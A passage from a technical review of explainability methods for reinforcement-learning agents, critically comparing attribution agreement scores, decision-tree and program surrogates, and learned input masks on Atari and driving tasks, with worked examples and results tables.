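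The order is plausible, but agreement on ghosts can't tell an agent that avoids ghosts from one that runs into them. A label names the action that a feature makes more likely, whatever that action is. Imagine a ghost to the west of Pac-Man and two different agents:

- The cautious agent goes east with a probability of 0.7, and with a probability of 0.3 if the ghost is removed. The ghost's label is "east" and the agent prefers east, so they agree.
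- The reckless agent goes west with a probability of 0.7, and with a probability of 0.3 if the ghost is removed. The ghost's label is "west" and the agent prefers west, so they agree as well.

Both agents can have perfect agreement on ghosts because the measure only detects that ghosts influence an agent's moves. An agent that never wins could be influenced by them in the wrong way. Similarly, the measure doesn't show whether an agent moves towards scared ghosts, which is the important question about them. Chen and colleagues had the data to check this, because every label is a direction on the grid. They could also have recorded how long each agent survived and how much food it ate, which would have tested their account of the learning process without using attribution.

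The difference between the ghost and food scores in the agent that never won is still informative because both scores come from the same network. A general property of the network, such as how decisive it is, can't easily explain the difference. Ghosts probably affected the agent's moves before food did. But there was only one network at each stage, so another training run might not follow the same order.

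### High agreement without an explanation

The scores discussed so far are low or hard to interpret. Integrated gradients show why even a reconstruction that matched the agent in every state would not necessarily be a good explanation.

Because of completeness, one can get such a match by adding up the scores for each action instead of counting labels:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(s,a) = \arg\max_a \big[F_a(s) - F_a(s')\big].$$

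If $F_a(s')$ is the same for every action $a$ at the baseline $s'$, the right-hand side is the agent's own action. For example, suppose four moves have Q values of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and all four have a Q value of 2 at the baseline. The sums are 3, 1, 0 and −1, so the reconstructed action is the first move, which also has the highest Q value.

The condition on the baseline is necessary. If the baseline Q values were 4, 1, 1 and 1, the sums would be 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the second move would have the highest sum unless one added the baseline Q values back in.

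None of this depends on what the network has learned, so an untrained network with random weights can also have an agreement of 100%. It doesn't depend on integrated gradients either. A method that gave the whole difference $F_a(s) - F_a(s')$ to the top left pixel and zero to all the others would produce the same sums and the same perfect score, but it wouldn't explain the agent's behavior.

Chen and colleagues' vote avoids this problem by ignoring the sizes of the scores. However, when the labels come from occlusion and action probabilities, the labelling method itself produces some of the agreement. Suppose a feature mainly lowers the Q value of one action. Removing the feature raises that Q value, and the softmax then shrinks the probabilities of all the other actions by the same factor, so the largest of them falls the most. Unless the feature was lowering the Q value of the agent's favourite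 action, it will therefore be labelled with the favourite, even if it has nothing in particular to do with that action.

In an extreme, made-up example, an agent's Q values start at 3 for west, 1 for north and 0 for east and south, whatever is on the screen. Eight features, all equally far away, also affect the Q values, two for each move. One adds 1 to the move's Q value and the other subtracts 1. These effects cancel out, so the agent would go west with or without the features.

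| Features | Labels |
|---|---|
| Four that each support one move | West, north, east, south |
| Three that hold back north, east and south | West, west, west |
| One that holds back west | North |

West gets four votes, north two, and east and south one each. The vote correctly predicts west, but the agent chooses west because of a constant in the network that no feature represents. With a different constant, the agent would prefer another move, and the labels would change to match.

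With raw Q values, the three votes for west would disappear. A feature that lowers the value of north would score −1 for north and 0 for each of the other moves, leaving those moves tied. This effect may be another reason why Chen and colleagues got better agreement from probabilities. It's unclear how large the effect is in real games, since a pellet influences moves in more complicated ways than a feature in this example. The untrained network from their training study is a good control because it has learned nothing about the game. If a vote on its labels scores well above 25%, the excess can't come from learned reasons.

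Both problems arise because the reconstruction has access to the network's output in the state whose action it is supposed to predict. A surrogate that predicts the action from the state alone cannot use that output. If the surrogate is also small enough to read, high agreement is much better evidence that its rules describe the agent.

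## Decision trees and other readable models trained to copy the agent

To build a surrogate that predicts the action from the state alone, researchers record each state the agent encounters during play and the action it chooses. They then translate the screens into objects a person would recognise and fit a simple model that predicts the action from those objects. The finished model makes its predictions without the agent's network.

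The simple model is usually a decision tree. It starts with a test on one feature, such as whether the ball's horizontal position is below 60, and the result determines which test comes next. Each path ends in a leaf that gives an action. CART, the standard training algorithm, tries every feature and threshold, splits the states using the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each resulting group. It measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of the group's states in which the agent chose action $k$. The impurity is 0 for a group with only one action and 0.5 for an even mix of "left" and "right".

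### Copying a Rainbow agent on 13 games

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, used decision trees to copy Rainbow, a DQN with several later improvements, on 13 Atari games. They find objects without prior knowledge of the game by treating the most common colour in a frame as the background and grouping touching pixels of any other single colour into a sprite. A sprite's features are its appearance, the position of its lowest, leftmost pixel, and its velocity, which is the change in position since the previous time step.

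This method sometimes misidentifies sprites. The ball and paddle in Breakout have the same colour, so the method treats them as one new sprite whenever they touch. It distinguishes identical sprites, such as the ships in Space Invaders, only by their place in a list sorted by position. If the player shoots the first ship in the list, the second takes its place, and the velocity feature for "first ship" records a jump that didn't happen.

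Sieusahai and Guzdial offer a proof that the translation from frames to sprites is a bijection, meaning that each frame has its own set of sprites and no information is lost. They argue that each pixel belongs to exactly one sprite, so reassembling the sprites restores the frame. But the algorithm skips background pixels, so an all-black screen and an all-blue one would both produce an empty set. Storing the background colour would fix this.

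Even with this repair, the proof covers only one frame at a time (already shrunk to 105 by 80 pixels), while the agent's input is a stack of frames. The proof also doesn't show that a decision tree can use the sprites, since encrypting a frame is a bijection too, and a tree would learn almost nothing from encrypted frames.

To get varied games, Sieusahai and Guzdial had the agent do nothing for a different number of steps at the start of each one. They tested the tree by cross-validation on games with 0 to 24 idle steps, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, and also tested it on new games with 25 to 29 idle steps. They ran both evaluations again with sticky actions, the random repeats of the previous action that Machado and colleagues introduced, this time giving the tree the last action as an extra feature. The table shows the agreement between tree and agent, first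 in cross-validation and then on the new games.

| Game | Cross-validation | Cross-validation, sticky | New games | New games, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 89.5% | 81.6% | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| Gopher | 93.5% | 84.6% | 98.1% | 83.4% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 85.6% | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Star Gunner | 87.5% | 73.9% | 95.0% | 82.4% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Qbert | 97.5% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
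| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 78.0% | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 66.2% | 99.0% | 72.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7% | 88.1% | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 91.2% | 95.7% | 66.9% |
| Demon Attack | 87.7% | 79.6% | 67.8% | 64.6% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 77.6% | 58.0% | 76.2% |

The tree's agreement with the agent averages a little over 90% without sticky actions and about 82% with them. Chen and colleagues' vote reached only 34% to 46% on image games, but their agents were different and, unlike the tree, the vote did not learn from recorded choices. Demon Attack and Boxing have sprites that break the method's assumptions. In Boxing, the moving glove produces many different shapes, so the tree has few examples of each to learn from.

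On new games of Space Invaders, the tree matched the agent 99.5% of the time without sticky actions and 65.3% with them. Atari games are deterministic, so a game with 25 idle steps may unfold much like one with 24, and a tree can then score well by memorising what the agent did on each screen. Without sticky actions, scores for eight of the 13 games were higher on new games than in cross-validation, which is odd for a test of generalisation. Sticky actions make games less repetitive, so the lower scores are better estimates of how much of the agent's rule the tree has learned.

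The comparison may not be entirely fair, though. Sieusahai and Guzdial also report cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the surrogate gave to the agent's actual action. They used the default settings of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, which let a tree grow until every leaf contains examples of only one action. Such a tree gives the action it predicts a probability of 1 and every other action 0. The library replaced 0 with $10^{-15}$ to keep the logarithm finite, so each mistake adds 34.5 to the sum being averaged and each correct prediction adds nothing.

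This explains many of the reported figures. In cross-validation on Gopher, an error rate of 6.49% times 34.5 gives 2.24, the reported figure. On new Pong games with sticky actions, the calculation gives 5.7 and the paper reports 5.64. But on new Pong games without sticky actions, an error rate of 10% should give about 3.5, and the paper reports 0.33. A fully grown tree can't produce that, so the column with the 99.5% probably comes from a different kind of model or contains mistakes.

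The Asterix figures without sticky actions are also identical in both of the paper's tables, including the cross-entropy and margins of error, which may be a copying error. The cross-entropy of 0.137 fits the other results for new games better, so the cross-validation figure is more doubtful.

No baseline shows what a trivial rule would have scored. The agents trained for only a million time steps, which is short for Atari, and a half-trained agent may be very repetitive. In *ReShap*, an actor-critic agent took the same action throughout its recorded Ms. Pac-Man games, and a tree with a single leaf would copy that perfectly. The top three levels of Sieusahai and Guzdial's Breakout tree mostly test the paddle's position and velocity, and tend to lead to actions that continue its current movement. They note that this agrees with human intuition, but it could also mean that the tree has largely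 learned that the agent repeats its last move.

### Altering the sprites that the surrogate relied on

A surrogate can predict the right action for the wrong reason. In an October 2021 paper at a conference on AI and interactive entertainment, Sieusahai and Guzdial therefore tested whether the sprites that mattered to the surrogate also mattered to the agent.

For this test, the researchers replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees. They took 200 states from one game and ranked the sprites in each by their Shapley values for the predicted action. They gave the top 10% of sprites new feature values from other recorded states, producing 800 altered versions of each state. They kept the version that most reduced the surrogate's support for its original prediction, and ran the agent on it only after choosing it.

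The agent changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent had no part in choosing the alterations, so this is some evidence that the agent and the model copying it rely on the same sprites. The strength of that evidence depends on how often random alterations would change the action, and Sieusahai and Guzdial report no such control. The 72% would be impressive if the random rate were 10%, but would mean very little if it were 65%. Random changes could well have a large effect, because an agent's best two actions often have nearly equal Q values and a screen pieced together from different states may be unlike anything the agent saw in training.

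Results for individual games give some reason to worry about this. In Boxing, the surrogate matched the agent in only 58% of states from new games, yet the alterations changed the agent's action 86% of the time. In Asterix, the figures were 95.7% and 40.6%. Sieusahai and Guzdial conclude that the surrogate finds the important features even in games where it predicts poorly. The test may instead measure how easily any change to the screen affects each agent. A stricter test would check whether the agent switches to the action that the surrogate predicts for the altered state.

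### Small errors add up when the copy plays

All these comparisons use states that the agent reached, or altered versions of them. Letting the tree play the game is a harder test, because its mistakes affect which states come next. Suppose a tree agrees with a Pong agent in 99% of states. Sooner or later it moves the paddle the wrong way and reaches a position that the agent never does. The training data contain nothing similar, so the tree is likely to make another mistake.

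Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get. If a copy makes mistakes with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own play. For a concrete case, take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, and assume that the copy never recovers from its first mistake. The expected number of mistakes is then

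$$T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-\epsilon)^t \approx 37,$$

compared with 1 if mistakes had no consequences. Many games are more forgiving than this, since a paddle in the wrong place can usually move back.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a copy on the expert's play. Then it lets the copy play, gets the expert's choice of action for every state the copy reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new copy on all the data. After several rounds, the data include the states that the copy's mistakes lead to and the expert's action in each. A neural network is a convenient expert because it can label any number of states.

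The worst-case loss improves to about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the copy's error rate in the states it reaches itself and $u$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to the length of the game.

A surrogate can explain the agent's choices even if it plays badly, as long as people use it only for states that the agent visits. But in that case it probably lacks part of the agent's rule, such as how to recover from a bad state. Good play doesn't prove that the surrogate copies the agent faithfully, since there may be several ways to win.

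### Weighting states by what a wrong action costs

DAgger treats all mistakes alike, even though a wrong move in Pong hardly matters while the ball is flying away. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the agent's Q values to tell critical states from unimportant ones. Their algorithm, VIPER, collects data as DAgger does, but trains each tree on states drawn in proportion to

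$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between the return that the agent expects and the return after the worst possible action. Suppose that the three Pong moves have Q values of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 while the ball is far away, and 0.9, −0.5 and −1 when it is about to pass the paddle. The weights are 0.01 and 1.9, so the second state is 190 times as likely to be drawn. For agents without Q values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead. In that case the weight directly measures how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, which need not be the same as how much reward is at stake.

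Bastani and colleagues illustrate the problem with judging a copy by plain agreement, using an agent that starts in the middle of a row of states. Its best route goes left and turns off just before the end to earn the top reward. The far right end of the row has a reward that is almost as high. Of the two available copies, one always goes left, matches the agent at every step except the turn, and earns nothing. The other always goes right, disagrees with the agent almost everywhere, and earns nearly the full reward. The first copy scores higher on agreement, while the second scores higher on VIPER's measure. For someone who wants to know what this agent does, the first copy is arguably still better, because it describes the correct route up to the turn.

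In their Atari experiment, Bastani and colleagues copied a DQN that played Pong from images. The tree's inputs were the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. A tree with 769 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, achieved a perfect score of 21, as the DQN did. DAgger needed a tree about ten times as large:

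| Score reached in Pong | Smallest VIPER tree | Smallest DAgger tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

This tree's inputs don't include the opponent's paddle. If the DQN had learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball, as some Pong agents do, the tree couldn't have shown it, however well the tree played.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove facts about them. For a simplified Pong with no opponent, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in testing. But a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. They fixed the fault by adding one test at the top of the tree, and they then used the program to prove that the tree never loses. The original network didn't have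 this fault, so anyone who finds a flaw in a surrogate needs to check whether the agent has it too.

Later work has looked for better trade-offs. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger, but argues that they don't perform as well as trees of their size could. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) bases its imitation on the advantages of the agent's actions and fits other readable surrogates, such as linear policies.

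### Object lists and short programs for Atari

VIPER's Pong tree needed a list of quantities picked by hand for that one game. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) is software that lists the objects in more than 40 games. It finds them either by applying rules for each game about the objects' colours and where on the screen they can appear, or by reading their positions from the console's 128 bytes of memory. To discover what each byte encodes, Delfosse and colleagues compared the bytes with the objects found on the screen and changed individual bytes to see what moved.

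Reading the memory is about 50 times as fast as analysing the screen. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, averaged 94% across seven games, compared with 77% and 31% for two neural networks that learn to discover objects by themselves. The comparison shows that such networks have difficulty detecting tiny Atari objects, although *OCAtari* has the advantage of rules written for each game.

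Object lists can include information the agent doesn't see and omit information it does. In Ms. Pac-Man, the game's memory still holds the positions of ghosts that have blinked off the screen, so a surrogate could base its predictions on information missing from the current frame. The lists also leave out fixed scenery such as the maze walls, so a tree might have to learn from Ms. Pac-Man's coordinates where she can turn.

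*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that fits trees to these object lists and converts the trees into short Python programs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a program in this sense as an executable policy that people can understand, built from elements such as conditions and loops, though INTERPRETER's programs contain only conditions.

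The main improvement over ordinary trees is the oblique tree, in which a single test can compare two features. Whether the ball is above the paddle depends on the difference between their heights, which an ordinary tree can only approximate in many small steps because it tests one height at a time. If the ball and paddle can each be at 80 heights, an exact ordinary tree needs at least 159 leaves, while an oblique tree needs two. In Kohler and colleagues' Atari experiments, no ordinary tree came close to the agent's score, even with many nodes. The same limitation may also partly explain the poor Boxing results in Sieusahai and Guzdial's experiment, which they attribute to the lack of features describing objects relative to one another.

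Oblique trees have many more possible tests. Seaquest's 172 features have 14,706 pairwise differences, too many for the computer's memory. INTERPRETER therefore drops features that never change, which leaves 54 features with 1,431 differences.

Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the neural agents' scores in six of eight Atari games, all played with sticky actions. Sixteen nodes were enough to beat the agent in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Tennis was too difficult for a single program of up to 64 nodes, but two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better. These scores don't measure how often the programs chose the same actions as the agents, and a program that outscores its agent must sometimes act differently.

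Kohler and colleagues also dispute that VIPER produces smaller trees. On the original Atari Pong, they found that trees of equal size played about equally well on average with and without VIPER's weighting. They suggest that their result could differ from Bastani and colleagues' because they used oblique tests, limited tree size differently, or copied agents without well-estimated Q values. The tenfold reduction in tree size may therefore depend on Bastani and colleagues' set-up.

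Even a copy that agrees with the original on every decision can give a wrong account of how it works, as one experiment outside Atari shows. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which, as they describe it, gives set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting program reproduced every decision, but its conditions include whether nitrogen minus grain weight is below 13.5 and whether nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64. Grain weight and biomass change as the plants grow, so they can stand in for the date. An agricultural expert judged the important features to be consistent with agronomic principles. They may well be, but a reader would still get the wrong idea of how the original rule works.

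A readable program is at least easy to change. The Seaquest agent collected divers but didn't bring them to the surface, because the game gave it no reward for doing so. Kohler and colleagues added one line to its program to send the submarine up once it has a diver. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of games, up from 18.6%.

### Trees built from Shapley values

SILVER uses feature attribution to choose the training examples for its surrogate, which are the states on the boundaries between clusters of Shapley values. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (October 2025) applies a version of SILVER to Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. This version takes 1,000 recorded games, reduces each state to 16 numbers with a convolutional network, and computes the Shapley values of those numbers. It then trains a decision tree, a linear regression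 or a logistic regression to reproduce the agent's actions in the boundary states.

This leaves only 36 boundary states to learn from in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner. These are also meant to be the states in which the agent's choice is least clear, so the training data includes few examples of ordinary play. *ReShap*, by the same first author, instead trains on all the recorded state-action pairs.

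The linear regression has a more basic flaw because it treats action numbers as quantities. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, it computes 6.37 and rounds down to action 6. But joystick moves are numbered arbitrarily, so action 6 isn't meaningfully halfway between actions 5 and 7. It isn't surprising that decision trees generally did best and linear regression worst.

Here too, a model's agreement with the agent did not reliably indicate its reward, much as in Bastani and colleagues' row of states. A logistic regression agreed with one Ms. Pac-Man agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with the DQN in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the DQN.

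These trees are hard to interpret mainly because the 16 numbers have no known meaning. One path in the Ms. Pac-Man tree outputs action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. The three checks are easy to follow, but a reader can't tell how they relate to ghosts, pellets or walls. The paper acknowledges this and proposes using models trained on both images and language to find features with a recognisable meaning.

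### How large a tree people can read

A binary tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. If it is well balanced, explaining a single action takes about nine tests, which a patient person can work through, but understanding the whole policy requires understanding every leaf. Kohler and colleagues argue that trees like VIPER's are transparent, since one can always look up the rule behind an action, but too large for people to carry out the computation themselves.

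For an explanation, the last bit of performance may not justify a much larger tree. VIPER's 127-node Pong tree scores 20 out of 21 and is about a sixth the size of the tree with a perfect score. The additional 642 nodes presumably handle rare situations, which matter more to someone investigating a failure than to a casual reader. Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report the size of their trees. The default settings don't limit tree growth, so the three levels they show for Breakout may be a tiny part of the tree whose agreement with the agent they measured.

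Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prune them gradually. At each step, their method removes the nodes the tree uses least in play and keeps the change only if the reward stays above a set minimum. On a continuous version of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the average reward fell 13%, from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 206.4 with 32. A tree with 121 leaves scored only 136.8. Rewards varied by roughly 90 to 160 points around these averages, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, most of the original tree was unnecessary for reasonable play.

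Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves and acknowledge that they haven't validated this measure with people. The three-step rule from SILVER suggests that a larger tree with familiar features could be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure features. The choice of features may matter for oblique tests too, since the difference in height between ball and paddle is easier to picture than nitrogen minus biomass.

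Studies with people have only partly tested whether these models help users understand the agent. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, and INTERPRETER's program got the best ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust, but such ratings only show what people think they understand. The SILVER study asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action a decision tree would choose in four Ms. Pac-Man states, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust in the tree. This tests whether people can read the tree, but someone who got every answer right could still be wrong about the agent whenever the tree disagrees with it.

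Pruning can widen that gap, because Ringer and Tokic's method preserves the tree's reward rather than its agreement with the agent. In another version of Lunar Lander, their tree scored 233 before pruning, while the network it copied scored 149, so the two must already have been acting differently. Measuring agreement after each cut would show whether the smaller tree still matches the agent or has become a different policy that plays well.

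## Masks and attention trained to keep the agent's action unchanged

A decision tree replaces the agent's network with a simpler model. Another approach keeps the network and simplifies its input. If the agent still takes the same actions with most of the screen hidden, the visible pixels are enough to produce those actions, and a person has much less to look at.

The usual tool is a mask, an image with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the frame by the mask leaves pixels unchanged where the number is 1 and turns them black where it is 0. Most researchers who fit masks to existing agents rely on action matching, the principle that an explanation is good if it preserves or reproduces the agent's action. Others build attention, a similar kind of weighting, into a new agent.

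### Attention built into a new agent

Annasamy and Sycara's network, whose decoded pictures predicted its actions about 31% of the time, is a DQN with an attention mechanism near its output. Its first layers turn the screen into a list of 256 numbers, $h(s)$. For every action $a$, the network stores 20 lists of the same length, called keys, and each key $h_i^a$ has a fixed value $v_i$ between −25 and 25. The attention weights measure how well the screen matches each key, and the Q value is the weighted average of the keys' values:

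$$w_i^a(s) = \frac{e^{h(s)\cdot h_i^a}}{\sum_j e^{h(s)\cdot h_j^a}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a(s)\, v_i.$$

If "right" had only two keys, worth 25 and −5, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its Q value would be 19.

The weights show which stored patterns a screen resembles, but Annasamy and Sycara still needed blur maps to see which parts of the screen matter. The weights did help them understand why their Ms. Pac-Man agent ignored an extra pellet they placed beside its path. The agent was extremely confident in its first moves, which suggests that $h(s)$ never encoded the pellet.

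After 10 million frames, the network scored 6,132 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 2,251 for an improved DQN, though the network also had a better exploration strategy. It took about twice as long to train. When Annasamy and Sycara gave more weight to producing clear pictures from the keys, the pictures improved but the score fell by about half.

The main drawback is that the attention is part of a new agent. Someone who wants to understand an existing DQN would have to train this network in its place, and the new agent might behave differently.

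Several recent papers accept this drawback and train attention as part of the agent. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), an Atari agent learns an attention mask while it learns to play. Its first layers process separate patches of the screen, so each number in the mask corresponds to a known place. In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) train a robot-control agent's attention by comparing similar-looking situations that led to different returns. They report that the agent needs up to 2.52 times less experience to learn. In *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), several agents share masked states to help one another find the critical moments in a game. Lee and colleagues mainly want faster learning, while the other two methods are also meant to explain the agent's decisions.

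### Fitting a mask to a frozen agent

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent unchanged and train a second network, SSINet, to produce masks for it. SSINet reuses the agent's image-processing layers and adds a decoder that turns their output into an image-sized mask.

To train it, Shi and colleagues record 50,000 states and the agent's actions, then freeze the agent's weights and adjust only the decoder. With $m(s)$ for the mask and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the loss is

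$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi(m(s_i)\odot s_i) - \pi(s_i)\big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m(s_i)\rVert_1\Big].$$

The first term grows when the masked frame changes the agent's output. The second sums the mask's values, so it grows with the visible area. Without the second term, a mask of all ones would be optimal, because it hides nothing. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much change in the output is acceptable in return for hiding more of the screen. Training requires no labeled images, and the trained network produces a mask for a new frame in a single pass.

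The mask also has the same values for all four stacked frames. To show the agent which way a ball is moving, it must leave the ball's position in each frame visible, so a bright streak in the mask may just be the ball's recent path.

Turning pixels black to hide them has no effect on an object that is already black. Training will then hide the object to reduce the penalty on visible area, even if the agent depends on it. Shi and colleagues encountered this problem in Tennis and avoided it by adding a small value to every pixel.

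### What the smallest mask leaves out

The loss rewards the smallest mask that is sufficient for the agent's action, and this can differ from the set of features that influenced it. The toy agent with a pellet and a ghost on its left and two lives remaining shows how. It goes right with a probability of 0.73. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mask's values for the pellet and the ghost, the Q value of right exceeds that of left by

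$$4m_2 - 3m_1.$$

The lives cancel out. With everything visible, the difference is 1. The smallest mask that keeps it at 1 has $m_2 = 0.25$ and zeros everywhere else. (With the full loss and Shi and colleagues' $\alpha$ of 0.04, the ghost's value would be slightly lower, about 0.22.)

This mask reproduces the agent's probabilities exactly, but it hides the pellet, which was a real reason to go left. The full-strength ghost had to outweigh the pellet. With the pellet hidden, a quarter of the ghost's strength is enough, so the mask gives the ghost a low value even though the ghost decided the move. The mask also shows the agent a state that the game would never produce.

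There may also be more than one smallest mask. If two warning lights always come on together and either is enough to make an agent fire, the mask will keep one and hide the other, and the loss does not determine which.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a mask's values are not a strictly verifiable measure of importance, so they train several masks with increasing values of $\alpha$ and observe which regions disappear last. In a driving simulator, the nearby lane markings disappeared after the distant ones. This is a sensible way to rank what the agent needs most, but it still misses features that cancel each other out.

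### How well the masked agent plays

The driving simulator, Duckietown, puts the agent in a small car with one camera and rewards it for staying in the right-hand lane. Shi and colleagues trained the agent on one map and then tested it on ten, with and without masks. The agent earned a higher average return with masks on nine of the ten maps.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks keep relevant information and remove distractions. The results fit that conclusion, but the masked agent must have acted differently from the original, because the two would have earned the same return if the mask had preserved every action. The masks therefore seem to have improved the agent's driving as well as explaining it.

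On the map where masks didn't help, the agent came to a corner surrounded by grass and a lake. The mask moved from the white edge line to the background, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues call this attention shift and use it to explain the agent's failure. But the mask decoder probably hadn't been trained on such a corner either, so the mask may have failed independently of the agent. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) notes that input masks often work poorly in situations unlike their training data. It instead builds yes-or-no attention masks into each layer of a new agent, so it again doesn't explain an existing one.

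Shi and colleagues also tested how closely the masks match what a person would look at. They marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line as the "true" features, partly because human drivers use them, and trained masks for one agent with different values of $\alpha$. Neither the share of the lines a mask kept nor the share of the background it hid accounted for the masked agent's return on its own, but the product of the two explained 50% to 76% of the variation in return, depending on the map. This is good evidence that the lines help the agent drive, but not that it needs both.

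### One mask for every action

SSINet produces a single mask per frame, so it doesn't separately explain why the agent rejected the other actions. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, which makes a mask for each of the agent's $K$ actions. VisionMask fills the hidden areas with the game's background colour instead of black, so that hiding an object looks more like removing it.

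VisionMask's training has three parts:

- **Contrast between actions.** Through the mask for its chosen action, the agent should choose that action again. Through the masks for other actions, its preference for the chosen action should be weaker.
- **Contrast between visible and hidden areas.** If the agent sees only the areas that the mask would hide, its probabilities should be as even as possible.
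- **Size.** The average value of each mask should be close to a limit set by the user, for example 10% of the frame.

The first part pushes the probability of the chosen action as high as possible, rather than keeping the agent's original probabilities. For the toy agent, showing only the ghost raises the probability of going right from 0.73 to 0.98, so this part would favour a mask that makes the agent look more certain than it was.

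The second part counteracts this. If the mask keeps only the ghost, the hidden area contains the pellet and the lives, and an agent that sees only these goes left with probability 0.95. To even out the probabilities, the mask must include the pellet too. The second part therefore gives VisionMask some protection against hiding the reasons for other actions, although how much depends on the weight of each part.

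The size rule is less convincing. Zuo and colleagues want the mask for an unchosen action to be able to be empty, but their formula uses the absolute difference between the mask's size and the limit:

$$\Big|\,\text{average mask value} - a_{\max}\Big|.$$

An empty mask gets a penalty of $a_{\max}$, while a mask exactly at the limit gets none, so the formula as written sets a target size for every mask rather than a maximum. By choosing $a_{\max}$, the user therefore largely decides how much of the screen appears to matter.

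Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask in six environments. The table shows how often the agent chose the same action from the masked frame as from the original. Explainer is a similar mask network for image classifiers, and RISE combines the results of many random masks.

| Environment | VisionMask | Explainer | RISE | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9% | 92.2% | 80.5% | 16.9% |
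| Enduro | 98.7% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 27.9% |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 44.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 42.4% |
| VizDoom (3D shooter) | 87.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 76.1% |
| Highway driving | 98.1% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 97.6% |

VisionMask performs best throughout, but it was trained on almost exactly the task it is tested on. SARFA's scores were not designed to be used as a filter over the frame, so its low results are weak evidence of whether it finds the right features. Zuo and colleagues didn't compare VisionMask with SSINet, its most obvious rival.

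A high match rate is not enough to show that a map explains the agent's action. In the RISE column, the agent kept its action in 92.6% of Ms. Pac-Man states, even though RISE's maps gave nearly all pixels the same score and so explained almost nothing. VisionMask's 98.7% in that game is also not comparable with the 37% that Chen and colleagues' vote achieved, because VisionMask feeds the masked frame back into the agent's full network, while the vote replaces the network's final decision with a count.

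Two further tests evaluate how a mask ranks the pixels. The insertion test reveals the highest-scoring pixels first on a blank background, and the deletion test removes them first from the full frame. Researchers track the probability of the agent's action throughout both tests. If the ranking is good, this probability should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion.

VisionMask had the best score in 11 of these 12 comparisons. In Super Mario Bros., its insertion score was 67.6 to Explainer's 49.0, but in the highway simulator it scored 25.8 to SARFA's 25.6. Zuo and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest leads may not be meaningful. The choice of filler also affects the scores substantially. In Super Mario Bros., using black instead of the background colour lowered the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7.

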